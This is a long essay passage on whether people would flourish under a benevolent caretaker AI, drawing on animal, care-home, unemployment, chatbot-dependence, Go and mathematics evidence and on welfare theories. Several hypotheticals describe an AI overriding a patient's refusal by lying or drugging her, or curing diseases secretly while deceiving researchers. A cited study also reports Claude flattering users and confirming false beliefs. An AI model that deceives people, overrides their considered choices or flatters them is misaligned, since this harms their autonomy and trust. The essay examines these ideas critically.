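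Dogs facing an impossible puzzle often turn and look at a person, which many researchers have taken as a request for help. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues found that wolves and dogs that gave up sooner also looked round sooner. Some of them may just have been looking for something else to do. Lazzaroni, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2020), in *Why do dogs look back at the human in an impossible task?*, also warn that researchers may have read too much into the behaviour.

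So the difference between dogs and wolves probably has more to do with the history of the species than with the care a particular dog has received. The historical cause may be how each animal gets its food rather than dogs' dependence on people. Wolves benefit from persisting because they hunt large animals that are hard to catch, while a dog that lives on scraps often does better to leave a difficult meal and look for an easier one.

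## Does the animal evidence carry over to people?

Kept animals could be a poor guide to how people would fare under a caretaker AI. A person would know who was in charge, could ask for reasons and might reject them, whereas nobody can explain to an elephant why it lives in a zoo. Some of these differences are reasons to expect people to fare better than the animals do.

### How people differ from kept animals

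People would know that someone was keeping them, so they could lose something animals can't. A panda may mind a shut door, but a person can also mind that someone else controls the doors, even when they are all open. The animal studies probably understate the harm in this respect. But understanding can also comfort people, because a caretaker could explain its decisions to them. Stroebel could not explain to his monkeys why he took the lever away.

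People can also say what is wrong. Unlike a bored horse, a bored person would soon tell the caretaker. This gives the caretaker a large advantage over an animal's keeper, provided it listens.

People's long-term plans are a reason to doubt that the animal evidence carries over. The widow has planned for years to stay in her house. Moving to a care home would defeat that plan even if she enjoyed every afternoon there, and no experiment on rats could detect this kind of loss.

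The effect of status is harder to judge. People can find it humiliating to be looked after when everyone else manages alone, and most animals presumably don't feel humiliated by their keepers' care. But a caretaker AI would look after everybody, so nobody would be more dependent than their neighbours. Some people would still resent having a superior of any kind, and some want to govern themselves whether or not it makes them happier.

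People are also much better than animals at finding things to do. They can invent games and songs with hardly any equipment, while a monkey in a bare cage has only what its keeper puts there. The boredom that seems to drive some contrafreeloading should therefore be less of a danger to people.

A superintelligence would understand people far better than keepers understand animals, so harm caused by a keeper's ignorance, like the early deaths of zoo elephants, shouldn't carry over. But harm caused by a lack of control would remain unless the caretaker used its knowledge to give people some control back.

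Some of these differences suggest that people would fare better than animals under a caretaker, others suggest that they would fare worse, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other. Evidence from people is a better test, although even the closest human cases are very different from life under a superintelligence.

### Noise that people could not stop

In 1974 the psychologist Donald Hiroto repeated the experiment on helpless dogs, this time using college students and loud noise instead of shocks. Some students could stop the noise by pressing a button, others heard noise they couldn't stop, and a third group heard none. He then gave them all a new device that stopped the noise when they moved a handle across it. The students who had been unable to stop the earlier noise failed much more often than the others to stop it with the handle.

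David Glass and Jerome Singer had already found that people could benefit from having control without using it. They played bursts of loud noise to volunteers and told some of them that they could stop it with a switch, but that the researchers would prefer they didn't. Hardly anyone pressed it. Those with the switch still persisted longer at unsolvable puzzles afterward, and made fewer proofreading mistakes, than people who had heard the same noise without a switch.

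A caretaker that people could stop might therefore do them good even if they never stopped it. But the volunteers benefited from believing that the switch worked, so a disconnected switch would presumably have helped them as much until someone tried it. Both experiments also used unpleasant noise and measured its effects soon afterwards, so they provide little evidence about the effects of years of comfort.

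### Choices in a nursing home

Nursing homes come closer to life under an AI caretaker, because residents get food, warmth and medical care while other people manage their daily lives. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, Langer and Rodin (1976) suspected that many residents were in poor condition partly because they had no decisions left to make, and that their condition might be reversible.

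At a meeting on the fourth floor of a Connecticut nursing home, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves. They could arrange their furniture, decide where to see visitors and choose which night to watch a film, and each could have a plant to look after. At a meeting on the second floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for making residents happy. These residents also got plants, but the nurses watered them.

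Happiness rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor within a month and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*. The gap between the floors widened by about half a point on an eight-point scale. Nurses saw a much bigger difference, rating 93 per cent of the fourth-floor residents as improved, against 21 per cent on the second floor.

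The researchers used a coin toss to assign whole floors rather than individual residents. Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, points out that one floor might have had more sunshine, fitter residents or kinder staff. With only one floor in each group, no statistical test can rule this out. The study also had no comparison floor without a speech from the administrator, so responsibility may have helped the fourth floor's residents, or the promise to take care of everything may have harmed the second floor's.

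The study is famous largely because of a follow-up that Rodin and Langer published in 1977. After 18 months, 7 of 47 residents in the responsibility group had died, compared with 13 of 44 in the other group. They reported a *z*-score of 3.14, which would make a gap like this very unlikely to arise by chance. A year later they corrected the score to 1.73, which they called "only marginally significant", and asked readers to interpret the difference in deaths more cautiously.

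With a score of 1.73, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8 times in 100, even if the floors had been identical in every other way. Few readers noticed the correction. McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* reports that the psychologist James Coyne counted 848 citations of the study and six of the correction. Coyne calls any effect on deaths in so small a study probably spurious. Hall goes further and concludes that there was no true effect, but an experiment of this size could easily miss a real one, so the deaths aren't good evidence either way.

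### Visits that residents could schedule

Richard Schulz ran a better-designed experiment, also published in 1976. He randomly assigned each of about 40 retirement home residents to one of four groups. *The Ecology of Older Adult Locus of Control, Mindlessness, and Self-Esteem* (Schiamberg, Chin and Spell, 1985) reports that college students visited three of the groups. One group decided how often the students came and how long they stayed. Another had no say but knew the times in advance. Students visited the third without warning, and the fourth had no visits.

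Schulz's study is close to a yoked design with a pleasant event, and Schulz kept the amount of visiting similar across the three groups that had visitors. Residents who chose the visit times ended up healthier, more active and happier than those who had surprise visits or none, but residents who only knew the times did just as well.

In this experiment, control seems to have helped because it let people know what was coming. This makes it more plausible that yoked animals suffer partly from uncertainty, which a caretaker could remove while still making every decision. Ten people per group is too few to show that control has no benefit beyond prediction, but no study using pleasant events has shown that it has much.

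The visits ended with the study. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa went back two to three and a half years later and published their findings in 1978. The residents who had benefited most had declined sharply in health and enthusiasm for life, while the others had stayed about the same. The study was small, but losing something good may have been worse for these residents than never having had it, as it seems to have been for Stroebel's monkeys. Residents who had known when the students would visit but hadn't controlled the schedule also declined, so the decline wasn't simply due to losing control, and the residents may have missed the students themselves.

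The residents in Langer and Rodin's study kept their plants and their choices, which may be why nurses still rated them higher after 18 months. An AI caretaker that gave people some control as an experiment and then withdrew it could leave them worse off than before.

### Later evidence from care homes

Later studies of care homes mostly agree with Langer and Rodin, but their evidence isn't much stronger. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* compared 14 residents who got a similar message and real opportunities to make decisions with 14 who were told about the home's commitment to caring for them. The residents with more control felt more competent and had higher self-esteem. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* describes homes that had fewer adverse health events after they let residents direct more of their own routine. Those homes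 also became more homelike in other ways, so control may not explain all of the improvement.

Schiamberg and colleagues also cite a review which found that old people did better after moving when they had more choice about the move and when their new surroundings were more predictable. If having a choice caused some of that improvement, the AI that moved the widow against her will would reduce the benefit it intended. But people who choose to move may also be healthier or have better homes to go to.

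Needing help doesn't seem to rule out feeling in charge. *Autonomy among physically frail older people in nursing home settings*, a plan for a trial, cites research in which people who depended on others for everyday tasks still felt autonomous as long as they could make decisions that mattered to them. In *Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care*, a review, residents connected autonomy with dignity and respect. They wanted choices about food, sleep, clothes, visitors, money and how to decorate their rooms. A caretaker could leave people all these choices and still run the world. But these residents were already living in care homes, and the review can't show how much they minded no longer living in their own homes.

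### Do people everywhere need autonomy?

Research on larger groups often draws on self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. They argue that people in every culture need autonomy, competence and close relationships. Autonomy here means feeling that one's actions are one's own, so a person can accept help and still be fully autonomous, for example by willingly following a doctor's advice.

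In 2018 Shi Yu, Chantal Levesque-Bristol and Yukiko Maeda combined 36 samples from the United States and East Asia to test critics' long-standing suspicion that autonomy is a Western preference. They found a correlation of about 0.46 between autonomy and well-being (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), with no clear difference between the regions. A larger analysis by Gavin Slemp and colleagues (2024), covering nearly 900 samples, found that people whose managers, teachers or others supported their autonomy and competence tended to report greater well-being.

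Nearly all this evidence is correlational, and the correlation probably exaggerates the effect of autonomy. Cheerful people tend to rate both their freedom and their lives highly, and illness can reduce both control and happiness. *Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality*, for instance, found that people who felt more in control were less likely to die over the next 12 years, even after adjusting for age and other differences. It concludes that the link is partly causal, but this is hard to accept from observation alone, because people in failing health often notice that they are losing control.

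The link also doesn't hold at every age. *Awareness of Age-Related Change as a Behavioral Determinant of Survival Time* found that perceived control had no significant effect on how long very old people lived, and found a hint that fatalism might protect them. When people can no longer change much, accepting this may be better than struggling.

Experiments give smaller effects than surveys. Nikos Ntoumanis and colleagues (2021) combined 73 studies of health programmes that tried to support people's autonomy and competence, for example by training staff to offer choices and explain reasons instead of giving orders. On average, the programmes produced small improvements in mental and physical health. They usually changed several things together, including how warmly staff treated people, so only part of this small effect comes from autonomy.

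Who makes a choice can also matter more than whether people make it themselves. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (1999) gave children in California word puzzles. White American children worked hardest at puzzles they had picked, while Asian American children worked hardest at ones they thought their mothers had picked for them. Neither group did as well when a stranger chose. The finding about mothers suggests that some people might do well with a caretaker choosing for them, but an AI would start as a stranger, whereas the children already knew and loved their mothers.

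### Does it hurt to be provided for?

Nursing homes provide for people who are also coping with age, illness and the loss of their homes. Lottery winners receive a lot without earning it, and they don't lose anything in exchange. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw, and compared those who had won large sums with similar players who had won little or nothing. Chance decided who won, so the comparison is nearly as good as an experiment.

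The winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading. It was modest, about 0.04 standard deviations for every $100,000 won. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average.) The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were even smaller. Nothing suggested that unearned wealth had made the winners miserable.

Most of them also kept working. In an earlier study of Swedish winners, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues found that yearly earnings fell by only about 1 per cent of the prize, or roughly $1,000 for someone who won $100,000.

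OpenResearch, an American non-profit, tested a regular income instead of a windfall. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Those who got $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others and spent more time on leisure. They felt less stressed in the first year, but the effect was gone by the second. The money didn't make people passive, but it did little lasting good for their mental health.

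These results count against the fear that comfort alone ruins people. They are much weaker evidence about life under a caretaker, because money gives people more choices. A lottery winner decides what to buy, and nobody can take it back. A closer comparison would be someone whose rich relative pays all the bills but chooses the house, the doctor and the holidays. People in the cash trial also knew the payments would end after three years, which gave them good reason to keep their jobs.

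### What people lose with a job

Unemployment looks like much stronger evidence that people need something to do. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser (2009) combined more than 300 studies and found that 34 per cent of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16 per cent of people with jobs. The average mental health of the two groups differed by about half a standard deviation. Some of the gap arises because people in poor mental health are more likely to lose their jobs, but studies that followed the same people over time, and studies of factory closures, suggest that unemployment also causes distress.

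People who lose a job usually lose income, which a caretaker AI would replace. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who studied an Austrian village after its factory closed in the early 1930s, thought other losses mattered too, because a job also gives people a timetable, company, a shared purpose, a position in society and a reason to be active. A caretaker AI could easily arrange the timetable and the company. A shared purpose would be harder to provide if everyone knew the AI could do the work better.

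Much of the harm of unemployment may come from its low social standing. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) followed unemployed Germans as they reached retirement. Their days hardly changed, but they became noticeably more satisfied with life once they could call themselves retired. Andrew Clark (2003) found in British data that unemployment hurt people less when more of those around them were also out of work. If nobody needed a job under an AI caretaker, having none would carry little shame, so evidence from today's unemployed probably makes that future look worse than it would be.

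People may not need much work to get its benefits either. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) used surveys that followed more than 70,000 British people of working age between 2009 and 2018. When people without jobs started working eight hours a week or less, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30 per cent on average. Working longer brought no clear further benefit. The effect may be exaggerated, because people who are already recovering may be more likely to take a job with short hours. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that people need a full working week to stay well.

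A caretaker that wanted only people's welfare might therefore try to find everyone about a day's work a week. It isn't clear that invented work would have the same benefit. The people in these surveys had employers willing to pay them, which is some evidence that somebody needed their work.

### What chatbot users hand over

Millions of people already choose to ask an AI what to do about their marriages and careers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for cases where this might be going wrong. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic.

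The researchers call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom shows someone's true values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each of these. A small model filtered out conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings came within one level of a human's, though that is a generous standard when there are only four levels.

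Severe cases were rare. In its own summary of the study, Anthropic puts them in everyday terms:

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | about 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms a user's theory that spies are following them |
| Value judgements | about 1 in 2,100 | A user lets Claude decide who is right or wrong |
| Actions | about 1 in 6,000 | A user has Claude make decisions in many parts of their life |

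Mild cases were far more common, with each kind appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Personal subjects carried the most risk, with moderate or severe potential in roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

Claude rarely pushed anyone into this. Users asked what they should do or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer. Some sent messages to partners or relatives exactly as Claude had drafted them. About 1 in 5,500 conversations showed signs that people had acted against their own values. In a few dozen of these, someone regretted sending such a message, and a common complaint was "it wasn't me". The true number is probably higher, since people who regret a message may not come back to tell Claude.

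Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got better ratings than average. Ratings were below average when people seemed to have acted on Claude's words or judgements against their own values. But people who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to be acting on them still rated Claude highly. Users who send ratings aren't typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply.

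This matters because developers use people's ratings to train models. In a further test, Sharma and colleagues generated 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts and used one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict the reply people would prefer, to choose among them. The model neither favoured nor avoided the disempowering replies. So training with such a model wouldn't necessarily make the problem worse, but it wouldn't solve it.

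Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but people may have grown more comfortable discussing personal troubles with Claude, or different people may have started sending ratings.

Most of the harm in this study came from an AI that flattered people or was wrong. A caretaker that understood people and told them the truth would avoid much of that. By the study's definition, such a caretaker could make every decision for the widow without disempowering her, as long as her beliefs stayed accurate and its decisions fitted her values. Sharma and colleagues say explicitly that deferring to someone isn't always a problem. The finding that does carry over is that some people hand their judgement to an AI without pressure, and like it. If a caretaker waited for people's consent before taking over, they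 might give it quickly.

### Skills that people stop using

Dependence can also build up when the AI is right. Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as disempowerment, and give the example of sailors who can no longer steer by the stars because they have satellite navigation. This view is reasonable while the satellites work, but those sailors couldn't fall back on the stars if the satellites failed.

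Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey to see what happens when AI help stops. Students who could use an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on mathematics practice problems than those who had only their books and notes. In an exam without the chatbot, they did 17 per cent worse than that same group. A version designed to give hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and did no clear harm to exam results.

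Adults learning something new show a similar pattern. In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a trial in which 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without. Within the AI group, people who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score much better than those who let it write the code.

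Experts may lose skills they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one worrying growth in 28 per cent of patients before its introduction and in 22 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed.

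### How closely the findings match

Learned helplessness has the clearest human counterpart. Hiroto's students, like the dogs, became worse at escaping because they had been unable to stop something unpleasant. A kind caretaker would seldom put people in that position.

The evidence that control over pleasant things helps is weaker in people than in monkeys and rats. Langer and Rodin found an improvement of about half a point out of eight, and Schulz found that advance notice helped as much as control. Health programmes that support autonomy have small effects on average. None of these studies tested what a considerate caretaker would do, which is to leave people all their everyday choices and take away only the final say.

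Contrafreeloading has only a loose counterpart in people. Lottery winners keep working, but they also want the pay, the company and an answer when people ask what they do. The loss of skill is a closer match. Like the pigeons fed from the hopper, students who had relied on a chatbot did worse only when they lost access to it.

Unemployment has the largest effect, and it has no close equivalent in rats. At the Swedish rate of 0.04 standard deviations per $100,000, someone would have to win well over a million dollars to make up for a gap as large as the one between people with and without jobs. This comparison is crude, because the Swedish figure is based on life satisfaction and the unemployment figure mostly on distress. But it suggests that a caretaker could help people less by making them all rich than by making sure that other people had a use for them.

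## Can people still achieve anything when a machine does it better?

A caretaker AI might never stop people from doing anything and still leave them with little that seemed worth the effort. A doctor could go on studying a disease the AI had already cured, and an engineer could design a bridge knowing the AI had a better design, but both might reasonably wonder why they bothered.

What people lose when a machine does their work better depends on what they wanted from the work. They might have wanted to be needed, so that something worthwhile would not happen, or would happen less well, without them. They might have wanted to be the best, or to do something difficult well. The same job can offer all three, so they are easy to confuse.

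A superior AI would end anyone's hope of being the best at whatever it could do, but as Amodei pointed out, most people already manage without being the best. The AI would also make people unnecessary for producing things like cures and bridges, though people would still want particular people in their lives. If a widow misses her weekly card game, her friends won't be satisfied with a better player, because they want her company. Difficulty would be the hardest of these to take away, since a sonata is just as hard for a person to play when a machine can play it perfectly.

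### Go and chess after the machines

Machines have been better than people at some board games for years. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Lee retired in 2019, and Courthouse News quoted his explanation that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

That sounds like the loss of being the best, but Lee also gave another reason in an interview reported in *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람* (연, 2026). He had hoped to advance the technique of Go and show others the way, but he couldn't do that while struggling to follow the AI, so he no longer felt needed. He had learned Go as an art with no right answers, and now players were studying from what amounted to an answer sheet. Since retiring he has written, taught at a university and designed board games, but he is still looking for his main occupation. Lee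 was 36 when he stopped, which is late in a top player's career, so AI may not have been the only reason.

Other professionals carried on and got better. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They had KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, choose its own move in each position, and scored the human move against it:

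Decision quality = 100% − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

If a move by the Go program KataGo gives a 55 per cent chance of winning and the human player's move gives 52, the player's move is 3 points worse and scores 97 per cent. The average quality of human players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

Players also became more original. Shin and colleagues measured how early each game reached a sequence of moves that nobody in their records had played before. That point had been coming gradually later as the stock of known games grew, but after AlphaGo it suddenly came earlier. The new moves had been about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves before AlphaGo, but were only about 0.1 points worse afterwards, even though the other moves had improved too.

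The players evidently learned something more general, rather than simply memorising the AI's moves. Their play still improved when Shin and colleagues left out the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice. It also improved after move 20, by which point 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. The study can't prove that AI caused the improvement, because it had no comparison group of professionals without AI. The researchers also didn't ask whether the players still found the game worth playing.

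Go players study with AI but have to compete without it, which may be why they gained skill while the Polish doctors seem to have lost some. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화* (장, 2026) reports that Lee now compares the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo, the current world number one, to that between heaven and earth. In July 2026 Shin came from behind to win a three-game match against KataGo, according to *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승* (이, 2026). He won the last two games with a two-stone head start. Winning was still hard, but without the head start he would have had no realistic chance.

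Machines overtook people earlier in chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and within about a decade no human could expect to win a match against a good program. Yet the website Chess.com, which opened in 2007, had 100 million members by December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. In January 2023 more than 10 million people used it in one day. Many of the accounts are idle, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in a lot of beginners. Still, the figures show that people will take up a game in huge numbers long after machines have mastered it, although they don't show that engines made chess more popular.

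In both games, a player who consults an engine during a human tournament is cheating, however good the moves are, because spectators came to see what the players could do.

### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematical research has no such rule. A proof is useful to other mathematicians whoever found it, and in 2026 AI systems began producing proofs faster than people could read them. *The summer AI ate math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in July Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, told a congress that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". Tao thought his colleagues first had to ask why they did mathematics at all.

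In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize. A week later, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he didn't expect to be "actually needed" to prove a theorem ever again. If he proved one, it would be for enjoyment or edification. He no longer knew what to tell his graduate students about careers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that the mathematician Ken Ono warned an audience at Berkeley that students might be entering a profession that would no longer exist. The audience responded with anger and frustration.

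Other reactions were more mixed. In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. On his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026), he guessed that she was feeling every possible emotion. That night she was already reading the proof and messaging him about it. She found it horribly written and full of "alien craziness", and suspected that a more natural proof might exist, but she thought people had a lot to learn from the aliens.

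Aaronson was enthralled. His 2026 post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* described dinner guests in November sitting with their phones out, waiting for the next proof to appear. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859, already felt to him like last week's news. He thought mathematicians were about to see a vast new area of mathematics that they had only glimpsed before, though he could understand colleagues who despised the companies for bulldozing their garden.

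People who mainly wanted to know the answers have gained a great deal. Bill Gasarch, another computer scientist, had always asked for help early with problems he wanted solved. He explained why in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026): "My curiosity far exceeds my ego." In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), he predicted that people would read the AI proofs, fix them where necessary and write enlightening versions. That would give mathematicians plenty to do, at least until AI systems learned to write better.

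Even then, people would have to understand things for themselves. A reader may need years of study before a perfect explanation makes sense. Bessis (2026) opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. If Thurston was right, an AI that proves theorems has taken over only part of a mathematician's job.

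People may also have adopted this view because they need consolation. In *Reports of my death have been exaggerated* (2026), the mathematician Sarah Hart was amused to see colleagues suddenly discover that mathematics was all about human understanding. She thinks that 20 years ago most mathematics departments looked down on explaining things. Hart had valued explanation for decades, so she can make the argument more credibly than they can. Established mathematicians can also be philosophical about AI more easily than students who haven't proved anything yet.

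### Achievement and obstacles

The philosopher Gwen Bradford gives a reason to think that people could still achieve things after a machine had surpassed them. In *Achievement* (2015), she argued that an achievement is a difficult process that competently causes some product. Difficulty means the process takes a lot of effort, and competence means the person understands well enough what they are doing, so a lucky guess is not an achievement.

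This definition doesn't require the person to be the best, or the only one who could do it. Someone who proves a hard theorem without help has achieved something even if an AI proved it last year. Zhou's friend, who prompted Claude until he held the Pokémon Blue record, may have achieved much less, depending on how much of the work was his.

Bradford thinks achievements are valuable largely because they exercise people's will and reason, so an achievement can be good for the person even if its product is worthless. A worthwhile product can add to that value, though, and a caretaker would affect how much it adds. Suppose a chemist works for ten years and finds a cure that the AI has been giving to patients for nine years. She has done something very difficult, but she hasn't saved anyone.

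In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but agrees not to carry it there, because without that rule there would be no golf. Suits then described a utopia where machines supply everything people need and have answered every scientific question. A man who wants to build a house can still build one, and a scientist can work on a solved problem without looking up the answer, as people do with crosswords. But since neither needs to, Suits thought both would be playing games.

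He believed that games made such a life worth living, but he wasn't sure other people would agree. Near the end of the book, his hero has a vision of people who decide that a life of games is hardly worth living. They start to persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than those the machines make, and that long-solved problems need solving again. Some of the mathematicians' statements in 2026 could be read as the same kind of self-persuasion. Rewriting an unreadable proof so that people can follow it is different, because readers lack a proof they can follow until somebody writes one.

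John Danaher is more confident about games. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he welcomed the end of paid work because he thinks such work is bad for most people. But he worried that automation would cut the connection between what people do and what happens in the world. People could try to keep up by merging with machines, or they could turn to games and similar pursuits in which little depends on the outcome. Danaher preferred the games, arguing that the skills, friendships and moral choices in them would be real even if the stakes were low.

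This answers the objection that a life of games would be fake, but it doesn't help someone who wants to make a difference to others. The chemist could become an excellent chess player and still miss being useful.

### Purposes in a solved world

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) extends the problem from paid work to the many unpaid things people do for the sake of results, such as exercising to stay fit or reading to their children to help them learn. With advanced enough technology, a pill could keep people fit and a machine could read to their children better than they do. An activity would then survive only if people valued doing it, or valued being the one who did it.

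Bostrom distinguished natural purposes from artificial ones, which people create in order to have something to aim at. Someone might aim to cross a desert on foot without any machine's help. The AI can't achieve this for them, since its help would defeat the aim. If people couldn't develop a strong desire for such a goal themselves, technology might even give them one.

A natural purpose is one that exists for some reason beyond keeping someone occupied. Bostrom thought some natural purposes might survive because they depend on who carries them out. A family may want to honour a dead grandmother by cooking her recipes and telling her stories, and a machine doing this for them would not honour her in the same way. Other people's wishes can also give someone a purpose. The widow's friends want her at the card table, so she has a reason to turn up that she didn't have to invent.

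Such purposes would probably be smaller than curing a disease or governing a country, but they already fill a large part of most people's lives. The people with the most to lose are those like Lee and the chemist, who built their lives around advancing something for everyone else.

### A challenge that the caretaker could remove

Most of these answers depend on the AI holding back. Suppose a woman is halfway up a cliff, and the caretaker could lift her to the top at any time. She needs just as much strength and skill to climb the cliff. Hart pointed out that the goal of climbing a mountain isn't standing at the top, and that a helicopter gets there faster. By Bradford's definition, the climb is still an achievement.

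The caretaker would change the climb more by promising to catch the climber if she fell. She would still need skill, but not much courage. Many climbers would accept this, since they already use ropes. Losing the danger would matter more to someone who wanted to be brave or to save a life, because both require real danger. A man who pulls a child from a river while the caretaker is ready to step in has still acted well, but the child would have been saved without him.

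Help that is always available can also stop people from starting. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher doubts they could have done a recent proof without years spent proving related results, and wonders whether anyone would put in those years if they could press a button and have the answer in an hour. This is like Yudkowsky's video game with a button for skipping the hard parts. The challenge stays real for anyone who takes it on, but fewer people may become good enough to try. Chess players avoid this problem by playing against opponents under rules. People could similarly ask the caretaker to withhold an answer until they had finished, and a caretaker that cared about them would presumably agree.

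People couldn't always turn down the AI's help for the sake of achieving something themselves. A father whose daughter is seriously ill can't refuse the AI's medicine for the satisfaction of finding his own. A benevolent caretaker also couldn't leave a disease uncured to keep doctors busy, since patients would suffer to give the doctors a sense of purpose. It could cure the patients in secret and tell researchers that the problem was still open. The researchers' work would be as difficult as before, but they would falsely believe that others needed it, much like someone deceived by Nozick's experience machine.

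So a challenge can be real even if an AI could remove it, but only where people can fail safely and have some reason to do the thing themselves. Sport, art, learning and much of family life meet both conditions, and perhaps the widow's stairs do too. Living alone at 82 is difficult, and she may be proud of doing it well. She could keep living alone with a stairlift that she was free not to use, but not if she moved to the care home.

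## Whose judgement of a good life should the caretaker follow?

The widow and the AI can usually compromise. If the AI installs a stairlift and she stays in her house, both get most of what they wanted, but other choices allow no compromise.

Suppose a 60-year-old violinist has a slow-growing tumour, and the only cure known even to a superintelligent AI is an operation that would leave her left hand too weak to play. She understands this and refuses. The AI correctly predicts that without the operation she will play for four more years and die with no regrets. With it, she would be miserable for a year, then gradually take to teaching and live contentedly to 80. On a scale from 0 to 10, the AI expects her happiness to average 8 in each of the four years without the operation, or 2 in the first year after it and 7 in each of the next 19.

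Without the operation: 4 × 8 = 32

With the operation: 2 + (19 × 7) = 135

### What each theory of welfare recommends

An AI that aimed to make her life as pleasant as possible would operate despite her refusal. Force would frighten her, so it might prefer to lie to her or drug her until she agreed. Under hedonism, this would be wrong only if it made her less happy in the end. That is hard to accept, because the AI would be treating her carefully considered decision as an obstacle. But sixteen extra years are a lot to lose, and her friends might well wish someone would change her mind.

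An AI that served her actual desires would leave her alone, since she wants to play more than she wants to live to 80. This seems right if her decision is settled, but less so if she refused in the first shock of the diagnosis and would feel differently within a month. It is also unclear which desires the AI should count. If it counts every desire she will ever have, it may favour the operation, because she would have 16 more years of wanting things and getting them.

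Appealing to informed desires doesn't tell the caretaker whose judgement to follow either. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a version of this view on which the violinist's good depends on what a fully informed version of her would advise her to want. She already knows the medical facts, but she doesn't know how it feels to be a contented teacher of 70. An adviser who did know might recommend the operation, and the AI would then overrule the violinist on the advice of a hypothetical person. If the adviser also had to share her devotion to playing, the advice might be to refuse. The answer therefore depends on how much of the violinist's actual character the AI preserves when it imagines the adviser.

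An AI that served objective goods would have to weigh 16 years of friendship and learning against her music and her autonomy, but lists of such goods usually don't include weights. If long life ranked near the top, the AI would operate even if she never came to care about anything she did afterwards.

### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, hoped to spare an AI's makers from choosing a theory of the good life. He imagined a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred chooses box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky called this second kind of wanting Fred's volition. Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to everyone. The AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and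 had developed further together. It then acts where those wishes agree.

Fred would accept box B as soon as someone explained. Other extrapolated wishes might take years of education to understand, and some might make no sense to the people who supposedly hold them. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. If people's remote, wiser selves would value cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody can follow today, the AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists.

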